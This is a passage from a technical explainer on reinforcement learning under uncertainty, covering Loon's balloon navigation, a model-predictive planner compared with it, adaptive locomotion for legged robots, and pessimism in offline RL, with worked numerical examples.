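With 10 points still to earn, a reward of 4 counts in full, but a reward of 15 counts as only 10. Without discounting, the counted reward equals the change in the capped running total that Mead and colleagues used in return capping. Muni and colleagues add a Bellman equation and prove that repeated updates converge to the right values from any bounded starting point. Repeated updates with the earlier equation, applied to bounded functions, converge to zero everywhere, so the result is uninformative.

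One training run finds the best actions for every target, so the operator can choose any α at the start of an episode. On a small grid with craters, the agent switched to a longer, safer route when α fell to around 0.5 or 0.6. Muni and colleagues tested the method only with a table of values, using 5,000 levels for the target. A drone would need a neural network in place of the table, which they leave to future work.

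## Stratospheric balloons: steering with unreliable wind forecasts

Unlike the Delft drone, which could fly in any direction, a stratospheric balloon drifts with the wind, and it can measure the wind only where it is. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew these balloons 15 to 20 km up to provide internet access in poorly connected regions, until it closed in 2021. To serve an area, a balloon had to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. It steered by moving to an altitude where the wind blew the right way, pumping in outside air to become heavier and sink, or releasing air to rise.

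Forecasts cover the altitudes a balloon can't measure, but they are often wrong. Even with perfect forecasts, nobody could check every plan. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Loon's chief technology officer, Candido (2020), calculates that choosing between rising, sinking and staying every three minutes for two days gives about 3⁹⁶⁰ possible plans, or roughly 10⁴⁵⁸. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* that these difficulties ruled out conventional control, and they trained a neural network instead.

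### Correcting a forecast

Their controller first combines the wind forecast with the balloon's own measurements using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process is defined by a mean function m and a kernel k, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two points. For the balloon, the unknown function is the wind, m is the forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and k describes how closely forecast errors at different points are related.

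Suppose the balloon measures a wind y at altitude h₀, and its sensor has an error variance of s². At any other altitude h, the process then gives

mean = m(h) + [k(h, h₀) / (k(h₀, h₀) + s²)] × (y − m(h₀))

variance = k(h, h) − k(h, h₀)² / (k(h₀, h₀) + s²)

For example, suppose a balloon at 17 km has drifted east of its station and needs a westward wind. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and the correlation between errors at altitudes d kilometres apart is e^(−d), so the kernel is 9e^(−d). We set s² to 1. The forecast at 17 km is an eastward wind of 5 m/s, but the balloon measures 9 m/s. In the table, negative winds blow west.

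| Altitude | Forecast (m/s) | Corrected estimate (m/s) | Standard deviation, before and after (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km | 5 | 8.6 | 3.0, 0.9 |
| 17.5 km | −1 | 1.2 | 3.0, 2.5 |
| 19 km | −4 | −3.5 | 3.0, 3.0 |

According to the forecast, the balloon needed to rise only half a kilometre to find a wind that would carry it back. In the corrected forecast, the wind there probably blows the wrong way. The wind at 19 km still looks favourable, but the measurement has barely reduced the uncertainty about it. The real process works the same way but uses many measurements from the balloon's recent path, and relates errors across horizontal distance and time as well as altitude.

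Much of this uncertainty is epistemic, because the balloon can reduce it by flying to an altitude and measuring the wind there. But exploring uses battery power the balloon needs for other tasks, as atmospheric scientist Osprey points out in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the Loon paper.

The formula for the variance doesn't contain the measurement y. If the balloon had measured 17 m/s instead of 9, the forecast would have been wrong by 12 m/s instead of 4, but the standard deviations in the table would be the same. With a fixed kernel, the stated uncertainty depends on where the balloon has measured the wind, not on how wrong the forecast was. It can be well calibrated only while forecast errors are close to the size built into the kernel.

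### Aware of uncertainty, but not risk-averse

The network receives the estimated wind at a range of altitudes, the uncertainty of each estimate, and information about the balloon, such as its battery charge. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of notes on the paper, the blogger tkukurin (2020) adds that the altitudes are relative to the balloon's own and that the network has seven layers of 600 units.

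The balloon controller, like the Delft drone's network, learns quantiles of the return. But Bellemare and colleagues trained it to maximize expected return, and their learning algorithm, QR-DQN, normally chooses the action whose quantiles have the highest average. This is equivalent to always setting the Delft drone's α to 1. The controller accounts for uncertainty about the wind but gives bad outcomes no extra weight.

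Uncertainty can still change its decisions. Suppose a balloon is 14 km east of its station and must choose one of two altitudes and stay there for five hours. It will leave the area if the wind carries it east faster than 2 m/s. The estimated wind is the same at both altitudes, but the estimate's standard deviation is 1 m/s at one and 2 m/s at the other.

| Estimated eastward wind at both altitudes | Chance of being in range, standard deviation 1 m/s | Chance of being in range, standard deviation 2 m/s |
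|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 84% | 68% |
| 3 m/s | 16% | 31% |

If two altitudes have the same estimated wind, the balloon should choose the one where the wind is better known when the estimate is favourable, and the less certain one when it is bad. Both choices maximise the expected time in range, and neither involves a preference about risk. A controller that received only the estimated winds couldn't tell the two altitudes apart.

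### Training with wrong forecasts

Flight records couldn't supply enough training data because they don't include the winds a balloon would have met if it had gone up instead of down. Bellemare and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and added random noise to generate other plausible winds. They trained the network on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight.

The noise also makes the uncertainty inputs useful. If the simulated wind had always matched the forecast, the network could have earned high returns by relying on the forecast completely, and would not have learned when to rely on it less. Engineers often vary training conditions to prepare a policy for the real world, but here the variation also has to resemble real forecast errors, because the network learns from it how much a given level of uncertainty should affect its actions.

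The reward is 1 for each step within 50 km of the station. At the edge it drops sharply, and beyond that it halves with every further 100 km:

reward = c × 2^(−(d − 50)/100), for a distance d above 50 km and some c below 1

A balloon at 150 km therefore receives half the reward of one just outside the area. Without this gradual decline, a balloon far from its station would receive no reward whichever way it drifted, and the network would learn little about how to return.

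The reward is also lower when the balloon uses energy. Like the fixed penalties for the Safety Gym robots, this discourages something the designers want to limit. Sinking takes a lot of energy because the pump has to run, while rising takes almost none. At night the balloon depends on its batteries, which also power its communications equipment. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, report that learned controllers sometimes lower the balloon in the afternoon, while there is still solar power, which lets it rise later using little energy.

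The reward is the same everywhere within 50 km, so the balloon gains nothing directly by being at the centre. Greaves and Castro show a simulated case in which Loon's older controller, StationSeeker, heads for the centre and the wind pushes it out, while the learned controller stays in range longer by following the edge. Following the edge is sensible if the winds are roughly as forecast, but a smaller forecast error is enough to push the balloon out from there. A controller that maximises average reward takes that risk whenever the expected reward is higher.

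### Flights over Peru and the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon over Peru using an early version of the learned controller, while StationSeeker controlled a second balloon nearby. Both flew without human intervention. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to a measuring device on the ground throughout the test. Candido had spent years refining StationSeeker with colleagues but hoped the learned controller would win. Candido acknowledges that a single contest between two balloons can be decided by chance.

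The larger test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker was known to perform very well. A later version, Perciatelli44, controlled a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, equivalent to about three balloons flying continuously. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. The table gives figures from tkukurin's notes.

| | Learned controller | StationSeeker |
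|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 79% | 72% |
| Power use while in range | 29 W | 33 W |
| Power use at 50 to 100 km | 55 W | 39 W |
| Time to return from 50 to 100 km | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

Seven percentage points amount to about 1.7 hours a day. The learned controller used less energy when the balloon was in range and more when it had drifted out. Loon then adopted it for normal operations, with a separate safety layer around the network.

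These results are strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in the real stratosphere, but weaker evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. Osprey notes that equatorial winds blow in an unusual variety of directions, and that disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the task easier during the test. Balloons in the same region also meet much of the same weather, so the 3,000 flight hours are not fully independent trials.

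The flights also don't show how much the uncertainty inputs contributed. According to Candido, Loon's older navigation system already used Gaussian processes, so both controllers corrected their forecasts. But they chose actions differently, and the flights tested each controller as a whole.

### A planner that needs no training

StationSeeker was a set of rules that engineers wrote by hand. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that learned controllers had not been compared enough with methods that plan ahead. In model predictive control, a program uses a model of the system to predict the results of many possible sequences of actions. It carries out only the first part of the best sequence, then takes new measurements and plans again.

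Their planner repeats four steps:

1. Correct the forecast with a Gaussian process like Loon's. Assume that the corrected wind at each altitude is the same everywhere nearby and stays constant for the next 12 hours.
2. Generate 100 plans that each move the balloon to a random altitude, and add the previous plan and one that barely changes altitude. Keep the plan with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Improve this plan with up to 100 steps of gradient descent. The simulated physics is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any of the plan's 240 pump settings would affect the cost.
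4. Carry out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then start again.

The penalty at each step is the squared distance from the station in kilometres, plus up to 2,500 for a low battery. The battery term rises steeply as the charge falls through 10%, so a nearly empty battery is penalised as much as being 50 km from the station. Unlike Loon's reward, the distance term always favours moving closer to the station.

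The researchers compared the planner with Perciatelli44 in the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator from Google. Each of the 10,000 trials lasted two simulated days and took place within 10 degrees of the equator.

| | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Score on Perciatelli44's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Power safety violations per trial | 8.7 | 22.1 |
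| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner kept the balloon in range about 1.8 hours longer per day. It needed roughly 120 times as much computation, but that hardly matters for one balloon when each step lasts three minutes. The difference might matter more for a large fleet, and Candido saw how little computation the network needs to run as one of its main advantages.

The result did not depend on careful tuning. The planner still beat Perciatelli44 when it used a single random starting plan or a very crude model of the balloon's physics. It lost only when it looked 90 minutes ahead or replanned every 9.6 hours. Planning ahead was not enough by itself, however, since a different planning method, which sampled random plans without using gradients, did about as well as Perciatelli44, but 92 of its 1,000 trials ended early because of excessive pressure in the balloon.

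Correcting the forecast helped the planner more than knowing how the wind would change with place and time. The original forecast included those changes and the corrected winds in step 1 ignored them, yet the planner did better with the corrected winds. An equal mixture of the two was only slightly better still. The Gaussian process therefore helped the planner, even though the planner used only its wind estimate and ignored the uncertainty.

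### Why the learned controller lost

The planner also scored higher than Perciatelli44 on the reward that Perciatelli44 was trained to maximise, so a poor choice of reward can't explain the result. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent good long-term strategies, or that training may have failed to find the best policy the network could represent. They tested neither explanation, but they propose training the same network to imitate the planner, which could distinguish between the two. If the network succeeds, it was capable enough and the original training was the problem.

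Another possible cause is distribution shift. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training the agent for more than a month in Loon's production simulator, then fine-tuning it for 14 million steps in the public one. The version in the 2025 comparison lacked this fine-tuning, so it was tested in a different simulator from the one it was trained in, whereas the planner's model matched the test simulator's physics exactly.

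One source puts the fine-tuned version's time in range at about 38%, which would close most of the gap, but another implies about 34%. Pasetsky and colleagues could not test this version because they had no access to it, but they estimate that their best settings would beat it by 5% to 10% in relative terms even if the higher figure is right. On that estimate, a large part of the planner's advantage comes from the change of simulator and is weak evidence about learned control in general.

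### When forecasts get much worse

In the public simulator, the true wind is the forecast plus random noise. To see what happens when forecasts become less reliable, the researchers multiplied this noise by a factor μ:

true wind = forecast + μ × noise

The planner's advantage shrank as μ rose and disappeared around μ = 3, above which Perciatelli44 did better. Each level had only 100 trials, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

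The planner treats its wind estimate as the true wind, which can be harmless when errors are small but harmful when they are large. Suppose it compares two plans. The first keeps the balloon at an altitude where it has measured the wind, and is predicted to leave it 30 km from the station. The second moves it to an altitude it hasn't visited, and is predicted to leave it 20 km away. If the error in the predicted position has zero mean, the expected squared distance from the station is the square of the predicted distance plus the variance of the error.

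| | Measured altitude | Unvisited altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's cost | 30² = 900 | 20² = 400 |
| Expected cost, usual errors (3 km and 10 km) | 900 + 9 = 909 | 400 + 100 = 500 |
| Expected cost, tripled errors (9 km and 30 km) | 900 + 81 = 981 | 400 + 900 = 1,300 |

The planner chooses the unvisited altitude in both cases. This is right with the usual errors but wrong when they triple, because tripling an error multiplies its variance by nine. Even without risk aversion, a planner that minimised average loss and accounted for the size of the errors would change its choice when they tripled.

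The long interval between plans may also contribute to the planner's decline. After 72 minutes, an error of 3 m/s in the wind estimate puts the balloon 13 km from its predicted position, and an error of 9 m/s puts it 39 km away, most of the distance from the centre to the edge. Perciatelli44 can respond every three minutes. The noise test compared complete controllers, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from ignoring uncertainty and how much from responding late.

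Pasetsky and colleagues suggest a different reason for Perciatelli44's robustness. Its inputs cap the wind speed, which may prevent extreme winds from producing inputs unlike those in training. They did not test this, and they do not know whether the training included winds that strong.

The uncertainty inputs may also have helped, but they are not an obvious explanation. If the Gaussian process kept the same kernel throughout, its uncertainty estimates did not rise with the noise. They would still have shown which altitudes were less certain than others, but at μ = 3 they would have understated the uncertainty at every altitude by a factor of about three. For the same reason, adding these estimates to the planner, which the researchers suggest as future work, might not be enough unless the process also raised them when its recent errors showed that forecasts had become worse.

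### From the simulator to the stratosphere

The planner was tested only in simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that it would keep real balloons in range longer. Its model of the balloon's physics was exact, although the good results with cruder models suggest that this matters less than the wind. The simulator's winds come from a neural network trained on historical weather, and artificial noise represents forecast errors. A noise level of 1 is therefore a normal error as defined in the simulator, and the test didn't measure how often real errors are three times as large.

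Performance also varies greatly with the test conditions. Perciatelli44 kept balloons in range 79% of the time over the Pacific but only 32% of the time in the public simulator. AI Business quotes other figures from the Loon paper, 55.1% for the learned controller and 40.5% for StationSeeker. These probably come from Loon's own simulations, which, according to tkukurin, deliberately included many difficult conditions. A lead of eight points in one set of simulated winds could easily be larger, smaller or absent over a real ocean. Testing this would require paired flights like Loon's, with the planner steering one balloon and the learned controller steering another in the same weather.

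## Legged robots: adapting to ground they cannot predict

A walking robot has sensors that measure its joint angles and speeds, but none that measure how slippery a floor is, how far a foot will sink into sand or how much a new load weighs. The robot has to infer these from how its legs move, often within a fraction of a second.

### One gait for every floor

The standard preparation is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated episode, and sometimes during it, the simulator draws new physical parameters ξ, such as friction, mass and motor strength, from ranges the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return over all these simulated worlds:

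maximise over π: E_ξ[ E[G given π and ξ] ]

A policy that receives only the robot's current state usually can't tell the worlds apart, so one way of walking has to suit them all. Suppose a floor's friction coefficient f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and a robot walking at v metres per second stays upright only if f is at least v. A walk earns v if the robot stays upright and −1 if it falls. For any speed between 0.2 and 1, the expected reward is

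v × (1 − v)/0.8 − (v − 0.2)/0.8 = (0.2 − v²)/0.8

This decreases as v rises, so the best single speed is 0.2, which suits the most slippery floor. Worst-case training would choose the same speed. A robot that could measure f would walk at speed f and average 0.6, three times as fast.

Changing the range of simulated friction doesn't solve the problem. If the engineers extend it down to 0.1, the robot walks as if friction were 0.1 everywhere, even on dry concrete. If they narrow it to between 0.5 and 1, the robot walks as if friction were 0.5 and falls on every floor more slippery than that. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both outcomes in real robots, whose policies either become too conservative or, when real conditions are far from the simulated ones, fail catastrophically.

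### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A better policy would adjust its gait to an estimate of the hidden conditions. Teacher-student training makes this possible by first giving a teacher policy the true values from the simulator, so that it learns to walk well in each simulated world. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour using only what a real robot can sense.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built a system of this kind, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot without a camera. It works in four steps:

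1. The simulator supplies 17 hidden numbers: three for the load's mass and position, twelve for motor strengths, one for friction and one for local terrain height. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, z.
2. The base policy receives z, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs target angles for the 12 motorised joints. PPO trains the encoder and base policy together for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer.
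3. An adaptation module learns to do without the hidden numbers. It receives the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and outputs an estimate ẑ. Training minimises the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖².
4. On the real robot, the base policy chooses an action 100 times a second, while the module updates ẑ 10 times a second. The networks' parameters no longer change.

The third step is possible because a leg's actual movement differs from the commanded one in ways that depend on the load and the ground. During this step, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. The training data therefore include stumbles that the teacher's smooth walking would not have produced.

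The module estimates z instead of the 17 original numbers because some of those numbers can have indistinguishable effects. If a heavy load and weak motors call for the same action, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. In simulation, a version that estimated the original numbers did much worse.

| Method | Success rate | Distance walked (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the true hidden conditions | 76.2% | 1.35 |
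| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation with one fixed policy | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| Estimating the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 |
| Optimising z from trial runs in the test conditions | 41.7% | 0.95 |

These averages cover three training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each. Rapid Motor Adaptation closed 80% of the gap between the fixed policy and the teacher, although the test conditions were harder than those in training. Payloads reached 7 kg instead of 6, and conditions changed about once a second instead of every 2.5 seconds. At that rate, the half-second history includes movement from before the latest change about 40% of the time.

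The base policy without its module performed worse than the policy that never received z. A controller that relies on an estimate can therefore perform worse than a fixed one when the estimate is missing or wrong.

On the real A1, the full system carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. Without the module, the robot mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but failed to move forward above 8 kg. The full system also crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90% of runs. When the robot slipped, two components of ẑ changed and stayed changed while the floor remained slippery. The full system managed the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs. Most indoor tests had only five trials, so even success in all five is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

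### A belief without a stated uncertainty

The adaptation module outputs eight numbers and no indication of how reliable they are. Even so, a policy with memory can behave much as if it held a belief about the ground. Let a*(ξ) be the teacher's action under hidden conditions ξ, and let h be the student's recent history. A student that minimises the squared difference from the teacher's action learns to output

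a(h) = E[ a*(ξ) given h ]

This is the average of the teacher's actions over all the conditions that could have produced the history, weighted by their probabilities. A Bayesian statistician would calculate the same average from an explicit probability distribution, but the network learns it from many simulated examples without listing the possible conditions. *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory network's internal state as representing the posterior probability of the true state. That description is slightly too strong, because training only requires the network to retain whatever affects its output.

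The average also doesn't reflect how uncertain the student is. In the friction example, suppose one history shows that f is 0.6, while another leaves 0.2 and 1 equally likely. The student walks at 0.6 in both cases. In the second case, it falls half the time and earns −0.2 on average, when a speed of 0.2 would have earned 0.2. The teacher always has the true friction, so it never demonstrates how to act when the friction is uncertain. Researchers call the resulting mismatch the imitation gap.

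A policy with memory that learns from reward instead of imitation can avoid this error, because it learns from its falls that it should walk slowly until the history rules out the slippery floor. It still doesn't output a probability that an engineer could check. *LocoFormer* (2025) extends this approach with a much longer memory, and describes a single policy that adapts to the bodies and dynamics of various real legged and wheeled robots.

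### Learning when to ignore the cameras

The A1 had to touch an obstacle before reacting to it. Cameras and laser scanners give earlier warning, but they can make a reflective floor look like a trench, tall grass look like solid ground, or an overhanging branch look like a wall.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller for ANYmal to combine a terrain map with the feel of its legs. The teacher had a perfect map. The student's map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes, large offsets in 30% and noise so strong in the other 10% that it was useless. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, combines the map features m with the body sensors' readings into an intermediate state b′. A learned gate then decides how much of the map to use:

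α = σ(g₁(b′))

b = g₂(b′) + α × m

Here g₁ and g₂ are small networks, and σ keeps each component of α between 0 and 1. When a component is near zero, the controller ignores the corresponding feature of the map in this final step. The student learned when to do this, without a hand-written rule, by imitating the teacher's actions and reconstructing the true terrain from b.

The researchers tested the controller with a block of soft foam that looked solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, but when its foot sank, the controller lowered its internal terrain estimate and kept it low after the foot left the foam. On stairs, with its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first step, then raised its terrain estimate and climbed.

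In ordinary conditions, vision greatly improved the robot's performance. An earlier controller without vision began to fail at 20 cm steps, whereas the new one reliably climbed 30.5 cm steps and walked twice as fast on flat ground. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling. The hike took 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's suggested time for people.

The controller's main weakness comes from averaging over possibilities. When the map can't show what lies beyond an edge, the policy acts as if the surface continues, and the robot may step off a cliff. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses uncertainty "only implicitly" and suggest that an explicit estimate could let the robot probe doubtful ground with a foot.

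Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, added such an estimate to a smaller four-legged robot, the Go2, though they used it to detect bad camera images. Their student predicts each terrain feature ẑ together with a log-variance ℓ, and minimises

½ [ (z − ẑ)² × e^(−ℓ) + ℓ ]

For a given image, the loss is lowest when e^ℓ equals the expected squared error, so the network learns to predict its own error. A second network uses ℓ and other signals to decide whether to use the camera. If it rejects the image, the robot falls back on its body sensors. The switch is all-or-nothing because the teacher was trained only with full terrain information or none.

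The table shows success rates in simulation when the researchers severely corrupted the camera images. Each figure comes from 100 episodes.

| Training | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never practised blind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blind practice, no uncertainty estimate or switch | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| Full method | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

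Most of the improvement came from the robot's ability to walk competently without vision. The uncertainty estimate and switch together added 4 to 22 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe ℓ as a measure of epistemic unreliability, but the network learns it from errors on training images, so it is not guaranteed to be high for an unfamiliar kind of image. However, the switch did reject two kinds of corruption absent from training. The test left out jumps and narrow beams, because the robot must see their edges in advance and no fallback can recover where those edges are.

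Legged robots are now very agile when their vision works. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports that quadrupedal robots using a single onboard policy crossed stairs, gaps and fallen branches, with peak speeds of 6 metres per second during drops.

### Teaching a humanoid in one stage

Ordinary teacher-student training wastes data, because engineers discard the teacher's experience after training it and collect new data for the student. It also lets the teacher develop habits that the student can't safely copy. For example, a teacher with a map of the stairs walks down them confidently, but a student that can't detect the edge needs to be more careful.

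In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2025) trained the teacher and student policies at the same time for Digit, a humanoid robot with 20 motorised joints. The student learns from the teacher's experience as it arrives. The student also chooses a growing share of the actions, up to 20%, so the teacher learns from situations that the student's mistakes create. The student has a small recurrent memory and no camera.

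Over 4,096 simulated environments, the student succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 94% for a student trained in the usual two stages. The benefit is that training needed half as many samples, which saved about 12 hours of computing. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their final policy is better. Two of the rival single-stage methods reached 74% and 73%. A third reached only 27%, but the researchers lacked the details needed to reproduce it properly.

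The real Digit walked on wet grass, gravel and beach-volleyball sand without further training. It also crossed a whiteboard covered in poppy seeds, where the manufacturer's controller failed. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the team had doubted that the policy would handle rough ground because its results in simulation were "not terrible, but not great". The paper doesn't report how many of these outdoor walks succeeded, so it is unclear how often the robot would fall.

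### Outside the simulated range

The A1's 12-kilogram load shows that adaptation can extend somewhat beyond the training range. But the adaptation module learned which movements go with which conditions in simulation, so it has no examples of conditions the simulator never produced. Dai and colleagues add that history-based methods struggle under severe disturbances because they learn correlations between past movements and hidden conditions but don't learn to predict how the robot will move.

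Their slower remedy is to collect a limited batch of walking data from the real robot under the new conditions, use it to correct a learned model of the robot's movement, and retrain the policy inside that model. Several versions of the policy gather the data, because a single version would cover too few situations and the model would make plausible but wrong predictions elsewhere. They tested the method on a two-legged robot, with a load of 80% of its own weight and on an oiled surface. The policy must already be able to keep the robot upright long enough to collect data. Kumar and colleagues designed their method to avoid that requirement, since a robot that falls repeatedly while gathering data may break.

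Hardware faults can take a robot much further outside its training range. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength by only 10% in either direction, whereas a dead motor has none. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes joints that lock from joints that lose some or all of their power, and notes that heavy robots are less able to compensate because they can't step as quickly.

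Some faults also change what good walking looks like. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes expert policies for different faults, with rewards that depend on how many legs have failed. A robot that loses one leg should shift its weight over the other three, but in the worst cases it has to drag its body. Averaging a trot with a drag would not produce a useful gait. In *FT-WBC* (2026), a module on a four-legged robot with an arm explicitly predicts which faults are present, and the controller adjusts the body's posture to match.

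### Five shifts in a grid world

Most of these robots adapt with fixed networks. An agent can also adapt by continuing to train, and Wibowo and colleagues measured how well three standard algorithms did so in their small grid world. Each agent had to reach a target among 10 obstacles on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 of the 400 episodes, the researchers changed one part of the task:

- Starting states: the agent began on the right side instead of at the bottom.
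- Transitions: the obstacles began to move one cell per step.
- Rewards: the target's reward fell from 10 to 1, the obstacle penalty fell from 10 to 1, and the cost of a move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- Observations: the agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions.
- Implementation: the computer rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action.

They combined each agent's performance over the last 150 episodes into a score between 0 and 1:

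score = √(A × B) / (1 + (T/150) × (1 − D) × (1 − B))

B is the success rate at the end, and D is its rise from the lowest point after the shift. T is the number of episodes needed to recover to 90% success, or 150 if the agent never does. A is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted towards the average before it.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
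| Transitions | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Rewards | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Observations | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

DQN coped best with moving obstacles, which hurt PPO most, while PPO coped best with the shifted view. The scores are averages of five runs that often varied widely, so the smaller differences mean little.

The score is odd because the adjustment in A gives credit for success before the shift. After the rewards changed, A2C had lower average and final success rates than PPO, yet it had a higher score.

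The experiment also provides little information about the first moments after a change. Wibowo and colleagues measured the immediate effect using a success rate averaged over the previous 50 episodes, which a single episode can change by at most 0.02. DQN's seemingly negligible change of −0.02 after the new starting positions means that the agent failed its first episode in all five runs. Relearning through 150 episodes of falls would be impractical for a real robot, so these rankings don't show which algorithm would suit one.

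### Adaptation or fixed caution

The friction example shows when adaptation is worth its risks. If a robot spends the first tenth of each walk at a speed of 0.2 to gauge the floor's friction, then moves at the highest safe speed, which averages 0.6, its overall average speed is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, compared with 0.2 for the fixed policy.

Suppose a fraction q of walks include a sudden slippery patch that the adaptive robot detects only by falling, while the slow robot crosses it safely. The adaptive robot's average becomes 0.56 − 1.56q, which is higher than the slow robot's 0.2 as long as q is below about 23%. If the penalty for a fall is 10 instead of 1, the limit drops to about 3.4%.

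Adaptation is therefore the better choice when conditions last longer than the robot needs to infer them and the first mistake is only a slip, as with payloads and long stretches of sand. Fixed caution is better when the first evidence of danger is the accident itself, as at a cliff edge that the map doesn't show. But caution also works only within a limited range of conditions, and the robot that can walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2 still falls when the coefficient is 0.1.

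A robot can also adapt and keep a margin. If its friction estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1, it can walk 0.1 below the estimate and average about 0.5 without falling. The risk-aware ANYmal controller's adjustable level of caution could serve a similar purpose, but an operator has to set it. To set the margin automatically, the robot would need to estimate its own error, which neither Kumar and colleagues' adaptation module nor Miki and colleagues' controller does.

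## Learning from a fixed dataset: penalties for unfamiliar actions

The legged robots learned in simulators, where they could try any action and observe the result. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings of another policy's behavior. This is meant for fields such as driving and medicine, where trial and error can hurt people. Because the agent can't test actions missing from the recordings, it needs an estimate of its own error. Most methods use that estimate to lower the value they assign to unfamiliar actions, which researchers call pessimism or conservatism.

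The standard test is D4RL, a public collection of datasets. Many of the results below come from its three simulated running robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while a policy was learning, and "medium-expert" data combine medium data with recordings of a fully trained policy. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. In the harder AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from recordings of arbitrary walks, with a reward only at the goal.

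### How gaps in the data become optimism

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions that appear in the dataset 100 times, 25 times and once. If each action's outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors of the three averages are 1, 2 and 10. For simplicity, assume that each average is exactly one standard error too high or too low, with equal probability.

| Action | True value | Examples | Possible estimates | How often it has the highest estimate |
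|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 9 or 11 | 37.5% |
| B | 8 | 25 | 6 or 10 | 12.5% |
| C | 5 | 1 | −5 or 15 | 50% |

Each of the three estimates is right on average, but the highest of them averages 12.6, even though no action is worth more than 10. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate earns only 7.25 on average. The worst action has the highest estimate half the time because it has the least data.

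The Bellman equation then passes the error backwards, because the estimated value of an action one step earlier is its reward plus γ times this maximum. If every state involved a similar choice, the errors would build up to 2.6/(1 − γ), or about 260 at γ = 0.99. An agent that could act would try C, get a lower return than expected and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot do this.

Neural networks make the problem worse because they output a value even for actions with no examples. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the critic trains only on recorded actions, but its targets use actions from the new policy, and training steers that policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. In a comparison in *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), ordinary SAC scored between −4.3 and 0.9 on the three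 medium datasets, while copying the recorded actions scored 36.1 on HalfCheetah, 29.0 on Hopper and 6.6 on Walker2d.

### Three forms of pessimism

Subtracting two standard errors from every estimate solves the problem in the example. A's estimate becomes 7 or 9, B's 2 or 6 and C's −25 or −5, so the agent always chooses A. But if C's true value were 15, the agent would still always choose A and would never learn that C was better.

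A neural network has no simple count from which to calculate a standard error, and the main methods differ in what they use instead. MOPO puts the penalty in the reward. It trains several networks to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy on short imagined sequences in which the reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, and u is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, MOReL, which instead ends an imagined episode when its networks' predictions differ too much.

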